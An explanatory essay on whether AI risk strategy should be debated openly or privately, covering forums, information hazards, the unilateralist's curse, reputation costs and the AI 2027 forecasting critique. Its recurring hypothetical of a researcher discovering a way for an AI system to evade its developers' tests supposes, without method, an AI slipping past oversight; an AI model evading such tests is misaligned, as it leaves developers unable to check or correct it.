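# Open and closed debate about AI risk strategy: effects on coordination, herding and diversity in research

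## What the debate is and where it takes place

People who worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed since at least 2011 about how much of their thinking to make public. The dispute is mostly over ideas about how AI could cause a catastrophe, how soon it could happen, and what to do about it. Some researchers debate these questions on open web forums. Others send drafts to a few trusted readers or keep their conclusions inside the companies that employ them.

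A researcher might discover a new way for an AI system to evade the tests its developers rely on, and conclude that one particular company should delay its next model. If she posts the argument publicly, strangers may find any flaw in it, but people who want to exploit the weakness may also read it, and the company may take offence. If she shares it in a private document with fifteen people, she will probably get careful comments from several of them, but nobody else will learn that the problem exists. If she says nothing, she avoids the risk of being wrong in public but leaves the weakness for someone else to discover.

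Her argument belongs to strategic debate, the discussion of how AI could cause catastrophe, when, and what researchers, companies and governments should do about it. The part about slipping past the tests is a risk model, a stated account of the steps by which AI would lead to a large harm. Many risk models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Much of it is technical, and a safety researcher can spend years on it without entering strategic debate. The company she wants to slow down is a frontier company, which means it trains the most capable AI models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do.

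Strategy research is a related term with a more formal definition. Writing in 2019 for Convergence, an organisation that studies existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson defined it as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". They put it between values research, which is about what to aim for, and tactics research, which is about how to carry out a chosen plan. In this scheme, how to divide money and people among different existential risks is a strategic question, while how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI is closer to tactics. AI strategy is then strategy research about reducing existential risk from AI. Strategic debate is a looser term that covers all of this, including the forecasts used in planning and the dispute over which company should slow down.

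### The dimensions of openness

A company or a researcher can be open about one thing and closed about another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper that later writers on the subject often start from. He called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree. He observed that even the most open laboratory of the time did not install webcams so that outsiders could follow its management meetings. His dimensions are science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, expectations about future progress, goals, plans and governance structure.

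He favoured some kinds of openness more than others. Publishing algorithms and code freely could let competitors catch up with the leading developer, which might then be unable to pause for safety work without losing its lead. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. Openness about capabilities and expected progress would help governments and the public prepare, though it might also intensify competition between developers. He generally welcomed openness about goals and governance, partly because a developer that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to beat it.

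*Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), an essay responding to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, distinguishes technical information, such as research papers, data and source code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts, timelines and the membership of ethics boards. By that distinction, capabilities, expectations, goals, plans and governance are strategic, although a measured capability is also a technical result. Safety techniques are harder to classify. Bostrom discusses them together with risk analysis, which is also the category for risk models. A new training method is technical, but an argument that the method will fail on more capable systems is part of strategic debate.

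Krakovna summarises Bostrom as finding openness about strategic information likely beneficial in both the short and the long term. Bostrom is slightly less positive in the published paper, where he calls the effect of openness about capabilities mixed. Unless he specifies otherwise, he uses "openness" to mean releasing code and freely publishing scientific ideas, and his main warning about racing concerns those. Anyone who cites that warning against public discussion of plans and risk models therefore needs a further argument that such discussion has the same effect as releasing code.

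Anthropic's conduct in 2026 shows how much a company's openness can vary from one dimension to another. One of its mathematicians used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's AI model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The company thus displayed the model's capability without releasing the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also published a good deal about strategy. In January, Amodei (2026) set out in *The Adolescence of Technology* to map the risks of powerful AI and begin a "battle plan" against them. In September, he called for slower AI development in a blog post, CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

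The arguments among his staff were much less visible. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their companies' most powerful models, and even whether to train new ones. The public learned the extent of this debate from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a news report that drew on more than two dozen sources. So a company can publish its leader's conclusions about strategy while the disagreement behind them stays private.

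### The venues

Where a strategic argument appears largely settles who can read it and who can answer. These two kinds of access often differ.

| Venue | Who can read | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, EA Forum | Anyone | Anyone with an account, within the moderators' limits |
| Alignment Forum | Anyone | Members directly; others through LessWrong, if someone promotes their comment |
| Papers | Anyone, where access is free | Anyone, but a reply in the same venue must pass review |
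| Circulated private documents | Invited readers | Invited readers |
| Conversations inside companies | Employees, sometimes only one team | The same employees |
| Open letters | Anyone | Supporters by signing; critics must write elsewhere |

LessWrong is a discussion site about rationality that became one of the largest online venues for AI safety. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A great advantage of both sites is that strangers can find them. Reducing Suffering's *Why I Prefer Public Conversations* lists this first among its reasons for talking in public, and mentions a survey on Felicifia, an older philosophy forum, in which more than half of respondents had come across the site through Google. Posting is somewhat more restricted than reading. In the LessWrong thread *lw team is adjusting moderation policy*, a moderator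 suggested a default limit of one comment a day and one post a week to handle the number of users.

The Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for strategic and technical work on making AI systems do what their designers intend, is open to all readers but admits very few members. Everyone else posts on LessWrong and waits for a member or moderator to promote the contribution. In *the alignment forum should have more transparent membership*, a researcher who had applied three times complained that this amounted to waiting and hoping, and warned that the forum could look like an old boys' club. An administrator replied that being a member was closer to being a curator than an author. He wrote that almost all the researchers the team consulted when setting up the forum had agreed that they would not take part in an open online forum.

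The two also disagreed about what "closed" means. The administrator pointed out that most academic discussion happens in closed venues, and that the forum had made the field's conversation more public. The researcher judged openness by whether an outsider could join in. Anyone may submit a paper to a conference, and he had found it easier to get a safety paper into one, and to discuss it there, than to get a post onto the forum. Both descriptions seem accurate, since anyone can read the forum but it is hard for outsiders to reply there.

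Private documents are harder to survey, for obvious reasons. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from the participants, as in the LessWrong thread *why is so much discussion happening in private google docs*. The person who opened it had noticed that drafts on AI safety, shared by invitation in Google Docs, often drew ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, some of them from people who almost never wrote in public. Those who replied gave several reasons:

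- People who represent an organisation do not want an offhand thought on the record.
- An author can choose the best critics, and can make an embarrassing mistake in front of a few people instead of everyone.
- One commenter reckoned that polishing a remark for the public took him three to five times as long, which was often enough to stop him making it.

When drafts are shared privately, many of the comments are never made public. An author who disagrees with an objection can leave it out of the final version, and later readers will never know that anyone raised it. One defender of the practice thought it sensible to show rough drafts to a small circle and finished work to the public, and added that a critic could always post a neglected objection separately. A member of the LessWrong team answered that in practice people don't. One participant was more anxious in private documents than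 in public, because a poor comment might mean no further invitations, and had gained access to a couple of important drafts only after hearing of them by accident. These are the impressions of a handful of people, and nobody in the thread measured how common these problems are, but they agree that the invited circle sees arguments that other researchers do not.

It is unclear how much strategy work happened this way. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on LessWrong, commented under the article by Rozendal and colleagues that he had heard of a "fair bit" of non-public discussion among people at places like OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former research centre at Oxford. He added that few professional strategists engaged with his public posts.

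Conversations inside companies are the most closed. When Amodei worked at OpenAI, the company still encouraged its staff to share research openly, but he pushed for reviews of information hazards (risks of harm from spreading true information) and made many of his team's code repositories and chat channels private. He also wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies. The Information reported these details, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated its report in *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026).

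At Anthropic he sets out his views to the whole staff in long memos and twice-monthly talks. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article on one such memo, from 2022, in which he put the chance that AGI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent. The Post found the memo in court records four years later. Other forecasters would have wanted to question such an estimate at the time.

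Private material sometimes leaks early, and more people can then respond to it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) continued a public argument over a leaked AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. By then, Amodei himself was replying to a critic of the company.

### Coordination, herding and diversity

Venues also affect how researchers influence one another. Coordination means people or organisations fit their choices together to get a result none could get alone. Herding means choosing what others choose because they chose it, so that judgements stop being independent. Diversity in research is the spread of researchers across different approaches and assumptions.

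Coordination and diversity can conflict. Suppose ten researchers are working on a safety problem with three possible approaches, exactly one of which will work. The best available estimate is that the first has a 50 percent chance of being the right one, the second 30 percent and the third 20 percent. At least three people must work on an approach to find out whether it works. If the researchers each follow their training, four take the first approach, three the second and three the third, so all three approaches are tested and the group is certain to find the one that works. If they instead meet, compare their views and agree to pursue the most promising approach, all ten choose the first, and the chance of success falls to 50 percent. It is herding if some of them switch only because they see others switching, but the chance of success falls by the same amount if everyone switches for a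 good reason.

The conclusion reverses if an approach needs eight people. The four-three-three split then achieves nothing, and agreeing to concentrate raises the chance of success from zero to one half. The group could also agree to stay spread out, but six people would then have to accept work that they expect to fail. Both kinds of problem exist in practice. An agreement among frontier companies to slow down needs nearly all of them, whereas the search for a way to control systems that do not yet exist probably gains more from several independent attempts.

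Commenters on Rozendal and colleagues' article discussed a version of this problem. Wei Dai favoured a public strategy discussion alongside the private one, arguing that different arrangements produce different biases and a mixture would leave fewer blind spots. Another commenter preferred semi-independent teams, separate enough to explore different questions but still able to learn from each other.

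People take three positions on how openly to debate strategy. Some would limit public discussion because talking about dangers and plans can do harm. One commenter on the same article thought public strategy work had "likely negative expected value", since good work would run into information hazards and bad work would cause confusion. Advocates of open debate think most strategic work should be public, because criticism from many people improves ideas and newcomers can learn enough to contribute. Advocates of selective disclosure would publish some parts of their evidence or strategy and share others only with chosen people, deciding separately for each kind of information.

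## The case for limiting public discussion

People who would limit public discussion of AI strategy have several reasons, which support different limits. Some fear that a published idea will help someone do harm. Others fear that the most optimistic member of a group will decide for everyone what gets published. Some also worry about the writers, because public writing takes time and can damage their reputations, and people are less frank in front of strangers.

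### Information hazards

Much of the vocabulary for this case comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011). Bostrom named more than thirty kinds of information hazard, the risk of harm from spreading true information. Idea hazards, attention hazards and signalling hazards matter most for strategic debate.

An idea hazard is a risk created by a general idea, even without detailed instructions. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes showing that something can be done is enough. A researcher who has found a new way for an AI system to evade its developer's tests could leave out every technical detail and still tell a skilled reader where to look.

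An attention hazard is the risk of causing harm by drawing attention to information that is already public. An attacker has to search through countless ways to do damage, and a defender who discusses the worst vulnerabilities shortens that search. Bostrom observed that the better defenders focus on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. A careful public ranking of risk models would be an example of this hazard. The claim that warnings about AI speed up the race to build it is based on the same reasoning.

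Signalling hazards arise from what discussing a topic suggests about a person. Serious academics may avoid subjects that attract crackpots, for fear of looking like crackpots themselves. Bostrom saw a risk both to individuals, who may lose standing undeservedly, and to society, because the ablest researchers may avoid an important subject or bury it in formalism that crackpots find hard to imitate. This is an odd argument for silence, because society is harmed when researchers keep quiet to protect themselves.

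Rozendal and colleagues warned that people with conflicting goals can obstruct a plan once they know about it, and advised against naming such conflicts in public unless the other side already knows. A plan can also reveal facts that its author never stated. American officials justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, but the figures did not support this. Soviet planners inferred that it must have a hidden use and built their own shuttle.

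Bostrom catalogued the hazards without estimating how common or serious they are, and he did not conclude that people should publish less. In many cases, he wrote, the best response is to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of information are so large. Where the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to publish more. Clumsy suppression also backfires, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

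He also gave two reasons to distrust restrictions in general. First, they have often served special interests, and insiders whose status depends on access to secrets tend to overrate the need for secrecy. Second, norms of truthful reporting are fragile, and each convenient exception may weaken them, which is itself an information hazard.

How much weight to give information hazards therefore depends on several other beliefs. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, tried to separate them after OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse. People disagree about how bad the misuse would be and whether withholding works. If somebody else will soon publish the same work, holding back achieves little, although a delay can still give defenders time to prepare. People also disagree about how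 soon more dangerous systems will arrive, and so about whether to establish habits of caution early. Whittlestone and Ovadya also warned that restriction can concentrate power in a few wealthy research groups and nations.

The case for delay was made about research outputs and only partly applies to strategy. In computer security, researchers can withhold details of a flaw while the software's maker fixes it. The researcher with the evasion method could likewise tell the company and publish after a fix. There is no equivalent fix for an argument about which government would gain most from AGI, so delaying its publication would need some other justification.

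### Is good strategy work always hazardous?

In 2019, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit posed a dilemma in the comments under Rozendal and colleagues' article: good public strategy work runs into information hazards, and bad work causes confusion. He also expected prudent funders to stay away from a public strategy discussion set up alongside the private one. Both sides of the exchange are on LessWrong in *All of Jan Kulveit's Comments + Replies*.

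Siebe Rozendal replied that this was a very strong claim, since strategy covers much more than how to deal with opponents. He asked which hazards Kulveit had in mind and offered two counterexamples: *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which Eric Drexler pictures advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single agent, and "The Unilateralist's Curse", a paper by Bostrom and two colleagues. Rozendal thought both were good, public strategy research that had done more good than harm.

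Kulveit answered that a nonpublic process can produce good public outcomes, and asked whether anyone could point to a public discussion that had led to Drexler's report. But if the finished works were worth publishing, good strategy is not always too hazardous to publish, and the dilemma does not hold for finished work. This leaves a narrower claim, that drafts and early discussion may be too hazardous to publish because authors have not yet found and removed the dangerous parts. That claim is plausible, but Kulveit offered no evidence for it beyond his own experience.

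Rozendal and colleagues themselves give some support to the other half of the dilemma, about confusion. They accepted that poor research makes good research harder to find. They also worried that strategists might exaggerate how uncertain everything is, so that careful people would hold back while less careful ones took the lead. Both effects could also occur in private discussion, though fewer people would be misled.

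Another commenter on the article thought that strategy research could increase risk mainly through attention hazards, and so declined to go into detail in public. This is consistent, but it makes the argument very hard for outsiders to assess, because people who consider strategy work hazardous withhold their best examples. Readers mostly get analogies from nuclear physics and biology, where a dangerous idea can lead fairly directly to a weapon. David Kristoffersson, who co-wrote the article, took a different view when he defended a planned meeting on AI strategy. He said the field had to work out what to talk about and could not simply stop talking.

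### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people may publish too much when any one of them can publish alone. Suppose ten researchers know of a weakness in AI systems, and disclosing it would do harm. Each decides independently and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that disclosure is safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake and publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. With twenty researchers, it is about 88 percent.

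Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem and gave a general model of it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In the model, N people are considering an initiative whose true value to everyone is V*. None of them knows V*, so each forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. When V* is negative, the chance that a given person acts by mistake is p = 1 − F(−V*), where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. The chance that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, one person acts by mistake about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about one half.

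In this model, the highest estimate decides what happens, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. This holds even though nobody is selfish or biased towards acting, and individual errors are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because everyone else there thought the item was worth less.

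Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether this did more harm than good. They were more confident that Thomas Austin did more harm than good when he released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859.

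The curse also applies to drafts shared privately. If a researcher sends a hazardous draft to fifteen people, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to pass it on, the chance of a leak is 79 percent. On this argument, the number of people who know matters more than whether they learned it in private. All these figures assume that people err independently. If the ten researchers in the first example share a teacher or have discussed the question, their mistakes will tend to coincide, and the chance of disclosure will be between 10 and 65 percent.

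Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. The most obvious way to do this is to share evidence and reasoning until everyone agrees. But disagreement often persists, and when the dispute is over whether to release information, sharing that information may itself cause the harm.

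Someone who cannot consult the others who could publish the same information can still take their likely judgment into account. Her choice to publish makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against it. She should therefore judge the value of publishing as if all the others, each with some evidence of their own, had thought it a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious each person should be in a simple case where the true values and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. Each person should act only if her estimate is above 0.54 when two people can act, and above 1 when four can. They admitted that few humans could do such a calculation for a real decision.

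A less demanding remedy lets people think what they like as long as they act on the group's decision ("comply in action, defy in thought"). The group might follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or even let its tallest member decide. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following year. If a vote is impossible, each person can try to predict the result and act on that prediction.

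The choice of rule makes a large difference. The table shows the results for ten people who each have an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging any disclosure, harmful or useful.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful disclosure gets out | Chance that a useful disclosure is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can publish alone | 65% | Almost zero |
| All ten must agree to publish | Almost zero | 65% |
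| One person, chosen in advance | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote, with six needed to publish | 0.015% | 0.16% |

When all ten must agree, any one of them can block a useful disclosure by mistake. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. In Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but a single giantess refused. Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can likewise block a resolution, and any AI researcher can block a disclosure if researchers expect one another to stay silent whenever a colleague objects. The curse is therefore a reason to decide about disclosure as a group, but it doesn't follow that the group should usually choose silence.

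Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that history is a problem for the principle, because much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have favoured Ellsberg. They add that the curse could have done good overall in the past, if it offset an excessive deference to authority that has since weakened.

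*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, disputes that last point. It argues that people still face strong pressure to conform, including from loyalty to friends, lawsuits, and the loss of funding and promotion, and that another general rule in favour of conformity would add to this pressure. In areas where caution makes sense, such as weapons technology, the post argues that the dangers are already widely understood. People who want others to hold back should therefore argue from specific harms. This seems fair, but it is hard to do when describing the harm would itself be hazardous.

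In the comments, one reader suggested the compromise "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," meaning that people would form their own views independently and combine them before doing anything important. That is easier for a government considering whether to cool the climate than for a person with an argument about AI, because publishing the argument is itself the act. The same reader pointed out that if most people take their views from the same guru, a majority may amount to one opinion repeated many times. The very low figures for majority voting in the table would then no longer hold, and herding would invalidate them in the same way.

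Another commenter questioned whether the people involved usually share a goal. Many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret were taking part in what the papers exposed, so their silence is weak evidence that secrecy served the common good. Similarly, employees of a frontier company who agree that some weakness in its models should stay private may be right, but they also have jobs and shares to protect.

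### Time and reputation

One of the earliest detailed arguments over the burden of writing publicly about strategy took place in 2011 and 2012, in the comments on *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute*. The Singularity Institute was a small nonprofit concerned with the safety of future AI. (It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and kept most of its research private by default.) Luke Muehlhauser, the new director, was trying to make the institute more transparent and had found that this took a lot of work. Its first strategic plan had taken more than 100 hours.

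Wei Dai urged him to publish the reasoning behind the institute's decisions as well as the decisions. Dai wrote that this would encourage others to think strategically about their own choices, allow outsiders to point out errors, reassure donors, and help everyone working on existential risk to exchange ideas.

Muehlhauser agreed in principle and said he was working on it. But he said the arguments were scattered across dozens of conversations, and he had better uses for the time it would take to collect them. He expected to learn more from an hour with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and an hour with Bostrom than from four hours writing something up so that "passersby" could comment. He did think it was worth writing up questions he had already discussed at length with people like Christiano and Bostrom.

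Wei Dai thought he was overestimating the difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had once resisted explaining his ideas on decision theory, saying they would need a long series of posts. Public discussions on LessWrong made progress anyway, and some of the people they attracted became research associates at the institute. Dai asked him why he didn't explain strategy to readers just as he would to Christiano and Bostrom, and let those who understood help the others.

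Muehlhauser then gave a different reason, which was that readers without enough background would penalise him for sounding crazy. He compared this with the experience of the cartoonist Scott Adams, who found that people who disliked one of his blog posts would swear never to read *Dilbert* again. He also doubted that strategy would attract contributors the way decision theory had, since it might take at least five years to find out whether one strategy was better than another.

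Anna Salamon, who also worked on the institute's strategy, disagreed with Muehlhauser about this. She wrote that people at the Future of Humanity Institute sometimes sat around a whiteboard discussing strange ideas about AI, and felt they were making progress when one sounded more promising than usual. Muehlhauser said this changed his attitude a bit. Salamon added that she too had said public discussion would take too long, but that this was a rationalisation. Her real reasons were that she wanted to avoid alienating people and starting conflicts whose outcomes she could not predict. She guessed that these reasons were not enough to justify avoiding the discussion, though many people thought they were.

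She was speaking only for herself, and Muehlhauser may have been right about how to spend his time. But he counted only what he himself would learn. Much of the benefit Wei Dai listed would go to other people, such as donors and researchers elsewhere, who had no chance of an hour with Bostrom.

Silence did not protect the institute's reputation either. One commenter complained that Salamon's remark about alienating people was worse publicity than any detail could be, because readers would now imagine the worst. Earlier in the same thread, a questioner had said that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research, and blamed the lack of rigour in its publications. A defender replied that the philosopher David Chalmers considered its work on decision theory a major advance, but was frustrated that the institute had not done more to communicate it to academics.

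In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which quoted Muehlhauser's response to a draft. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, or incorrect but not answered by the institute "in clear argumentative writing". In the latter cases, the institute's reputation was suffering because it had not written down the arguments it had.

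Some strategy did reach the public around this time. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series on LessWrong, set out open strategic questions and a reading list. It acknowledges a version of Muehlhauser's point about feedback: nobody can try out several intelligence explosions (in which AI rapidly improves itself) and see which goes best. This problem also applies to strategists who work in private.

### Frankness

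People may also reason better about strategy when they can speak plainly. Carl Shulman, who worked at the Singularity Institute, made this case in *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute* when Wei Dai raised the idea of more open decision-making. Shulman liked transparency and admired GiveWell for publishing recordings of its meetings, but he worried that people who have to think about how they look to a varied audience will discuss important questions less accurately. He gave the example of discussing the weaknesses of possible conference speakers, partners and new staff, where frank remarks could hurt feelings and damage valuable relationships. Another commenter predicted that if the institute published its board meetings, the serious discussion would move to informal conversations beforehand and the official record would become "a work of fiction".

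Wei Dai found Shulman's worry reasonable. He said he was more interested in the institute's strategic reasoning than its tactical reasoning, and would be happy to learn it some other way. Shulman's examples all concern particular people, and an organisation can publish an argument about AI risk without publishing its opinion of a job candidate. Arguments and opinions of people are harder to separate when the strategic question is about somebody in particular. Anyone who argues that a certain company should delay its next model has to consider whether its leaders keep their promises, and might well say less about that in public.

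People comment more on private Google Docs than in public, which gives some support to the case for limiting public discussion. It does not show that the private comments are more honest, and one participant felt more anxious in those documents than in public.

A related fear is that people who take a position in public will find it hard to give it up, and that debate about strategy will split into fixed camps. The evidence for this is thin. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Wei Dai has a similar worry about building a movement around problems that may have no solution in the time available, such as protecting people from manipulation by AI. The movement's members could become overconfident, with their identities, livelihoods and social status tied to the approaches they propose.

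This could happen to a private team as easily as to a public movement. Employees who have spent years on their company's approach to safety also have careers and friendships invested in it, and outsiders cannot challenge arguments they never see. Dai worries that people will start such a movement without saying early on that the problems may be unsolvable unless AI development is paused for a long time. To avoid that, they would have to be more open about their doubts.

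## The case for open debate

Advocates of open debate worry that a small private group may not notice its own mistakes, and that nobody else can help with a danger the group has not described honestly. Wei Dai's list of the benefits of publishing strategy covered some of these concerns. Later writers added arguments about honesty, about how a society loses the ability to discuss a danger, and about who would make the decisions if a company built AGI in secret.

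### Finding mistakes

The argument from error correction assumes that small groups of like-minded people miss some of their own mistakes, that outsiders can see those mistakes, and that the group will listen. The first assumption is plausible, because people who join a frontier company may be more hopeful about its approach than people who stay away, and once there they own shares in the company and work with colleagues who agree with them. It is much less clear that outsiders know enough to help.

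In 2007, Holden Karnofsky wrote that large foundations keeping their data and reasoning confidential showed "the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time". He believed that useful knowledge was so widely spread that nobody could predict who would have it. GiveWell, and later the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worked extremely hard to publish their reasoning. But in *Some thoughts on public discourse* (2017), Karnofsky was "hard-pressed" to think of a public comment from an unexpected source that had raised an important new point and changed a view.

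He had received plenty of valuable criticism, but it came from a fairly small number of people who followed the work closely and usually had some relationship with the staff. He compared this to academia, where people unfamiliar with a field seldom change specialists' minds. He acknowledged that the other critics might sometimes have been right, and that his organisation might have been at fault for not learning from them. He also admitted that he valued public discussion less partly because he had become an insider who could usually get the information he wanted.

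This is strong evidence against the premise because Karnofsky began with the opposite view and spent years acting on it. Even so, he did not want to stop publishing. Some of his best critics had got to know the organisation through its public writing, and he wondered how the next generation of well-informed critics would develop if all the serious conversations happened offline. Commenters added that he had mostly counted benefits to Open Philanthropy. One reported saving months of work by using its published research. Muehlhauser had also left out benefits to other readers when he compared public writing with an hour of Bostrom's time.

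Outsiders fared better in a 2025 forecasting dispute. In April, the nonprofit AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with the code for its forecasts. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, examined the forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", meaning one that is better and much cheaper than a leading company's human programmers. titotal is a computational physicist and "certainly no expert" in AI, but the model was only about 300 lines long.

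One version of the model starts from the length of coding task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. This length first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before (4.05 months, then 3.65, and so on). The doubling times never add up to more than 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity in under four years from any starting point. A Reddit user had already found that changing the initial task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still left mid-2026 as the most likely date for superhuman coders, though the median moved to 2035.

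titotal also found a bug in how the code calculated the extra speed that AI would bring to AI research. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo at first doubted that it would move their overall forecast much, but Lifland later added that it might. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the team reported that fixing the bug delayed the median date by about nine months. It paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, under a bounty it had advertised for finding mistakes. All the corrections together, including a few of the team's own, moved Lifland's median in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

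The team said that hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027*, though some saw only parts of it. This private review missed these mistakes, perhaps because few reviewers opened the code. Openness helped outsiders find the errors, but only after it had spread them widely. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks of publication, before titotal's critique came out in June.

Some disagreements remained after publication. The AI Futures Project rejected most of titotal's criticisms and defended the curve that runs to infinity. It argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on a scale based on human working time. After more thought, it wanted to give this kind of growth more weight. Fixing the model also did not necessarily bring its dates closer to the truth. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's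 median for a similar milestone later moved from late 2029 back to mid-2028.

Karnofsky's experience is compatible with this case. Outsiders can help most when they have something to check, such as code or arithmetic, and when the authors want to hear about mistakes. They can help less with a judgment that depends on years of context. Someone who publishes only the conclusion that a company should delay its next model will therefore get less useful criticism than someone who also publishes the reasoning.

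Insiders also have to be willing to learn from critics. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) surveyed arguments against worrying about AI and sorted them "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Some of those arguments may well be mistaken, but researchers who assume from the start that they all are will be unlikely to discover that a critic was right.

### Honesty and joint action

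In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, argued angrily for openness. They described conversations with safety researchers, investors and politicians who privately thought that AGI development should stop but considered this impossible. These people publicly backed milder policies because they feared losing influence if they voiced an extreme view. Leahy and Alfour think that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention.

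Suppose sixty of a hundred experts privately favour a halt, but fifty-five of them publicly support only a milder policy they think governments might accept. A minister who counts public statements will find five supporters of a halt and conclude that it is a fringe position. The next expert who considers speaking up will see the same five and have good reason to keep quiet. The fifty-five have helped to create the political limits they think they are adapting to. Leahy and Alfour made this point by saying "YOU ARE the Overton window" to anyone who felt trapped by the range of policies that people treat as respectable.

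Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to stronger safeguards, or a pause, if its models become dangerous enough. The safety organisation ARC had described them as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour complained that people then told them most of the AI safety community opposed a halt. They wanted ARC and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to announce that in a sane world all AGI progress would stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10 percent chance of everyone dying. Safety staff and company leaders who agreed would say so too, and together they could plan openly against the organisations that kept racing, although the first people to speak would suffer personally for it.

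The most popular comment on the essay objected to the word "lying". The commenter said that most people would call the behavior misleading, or at worst a lie by omission, and that campaigning for a second choice is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they do not deny preferring $20. Likewise, someone could believe that a perfect society would pause AI and still think that scaling policies are the best thing to ask for in our society.

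This answers the accusation of lying, but the minister still counts five supporters of a halt even if the other fifty-five never say anything false. Another commenter suggested that organisations state both the policy they would ideally like and the one they are currently asking for. That would correct the minister's count without making anyone give up the milder campaign.

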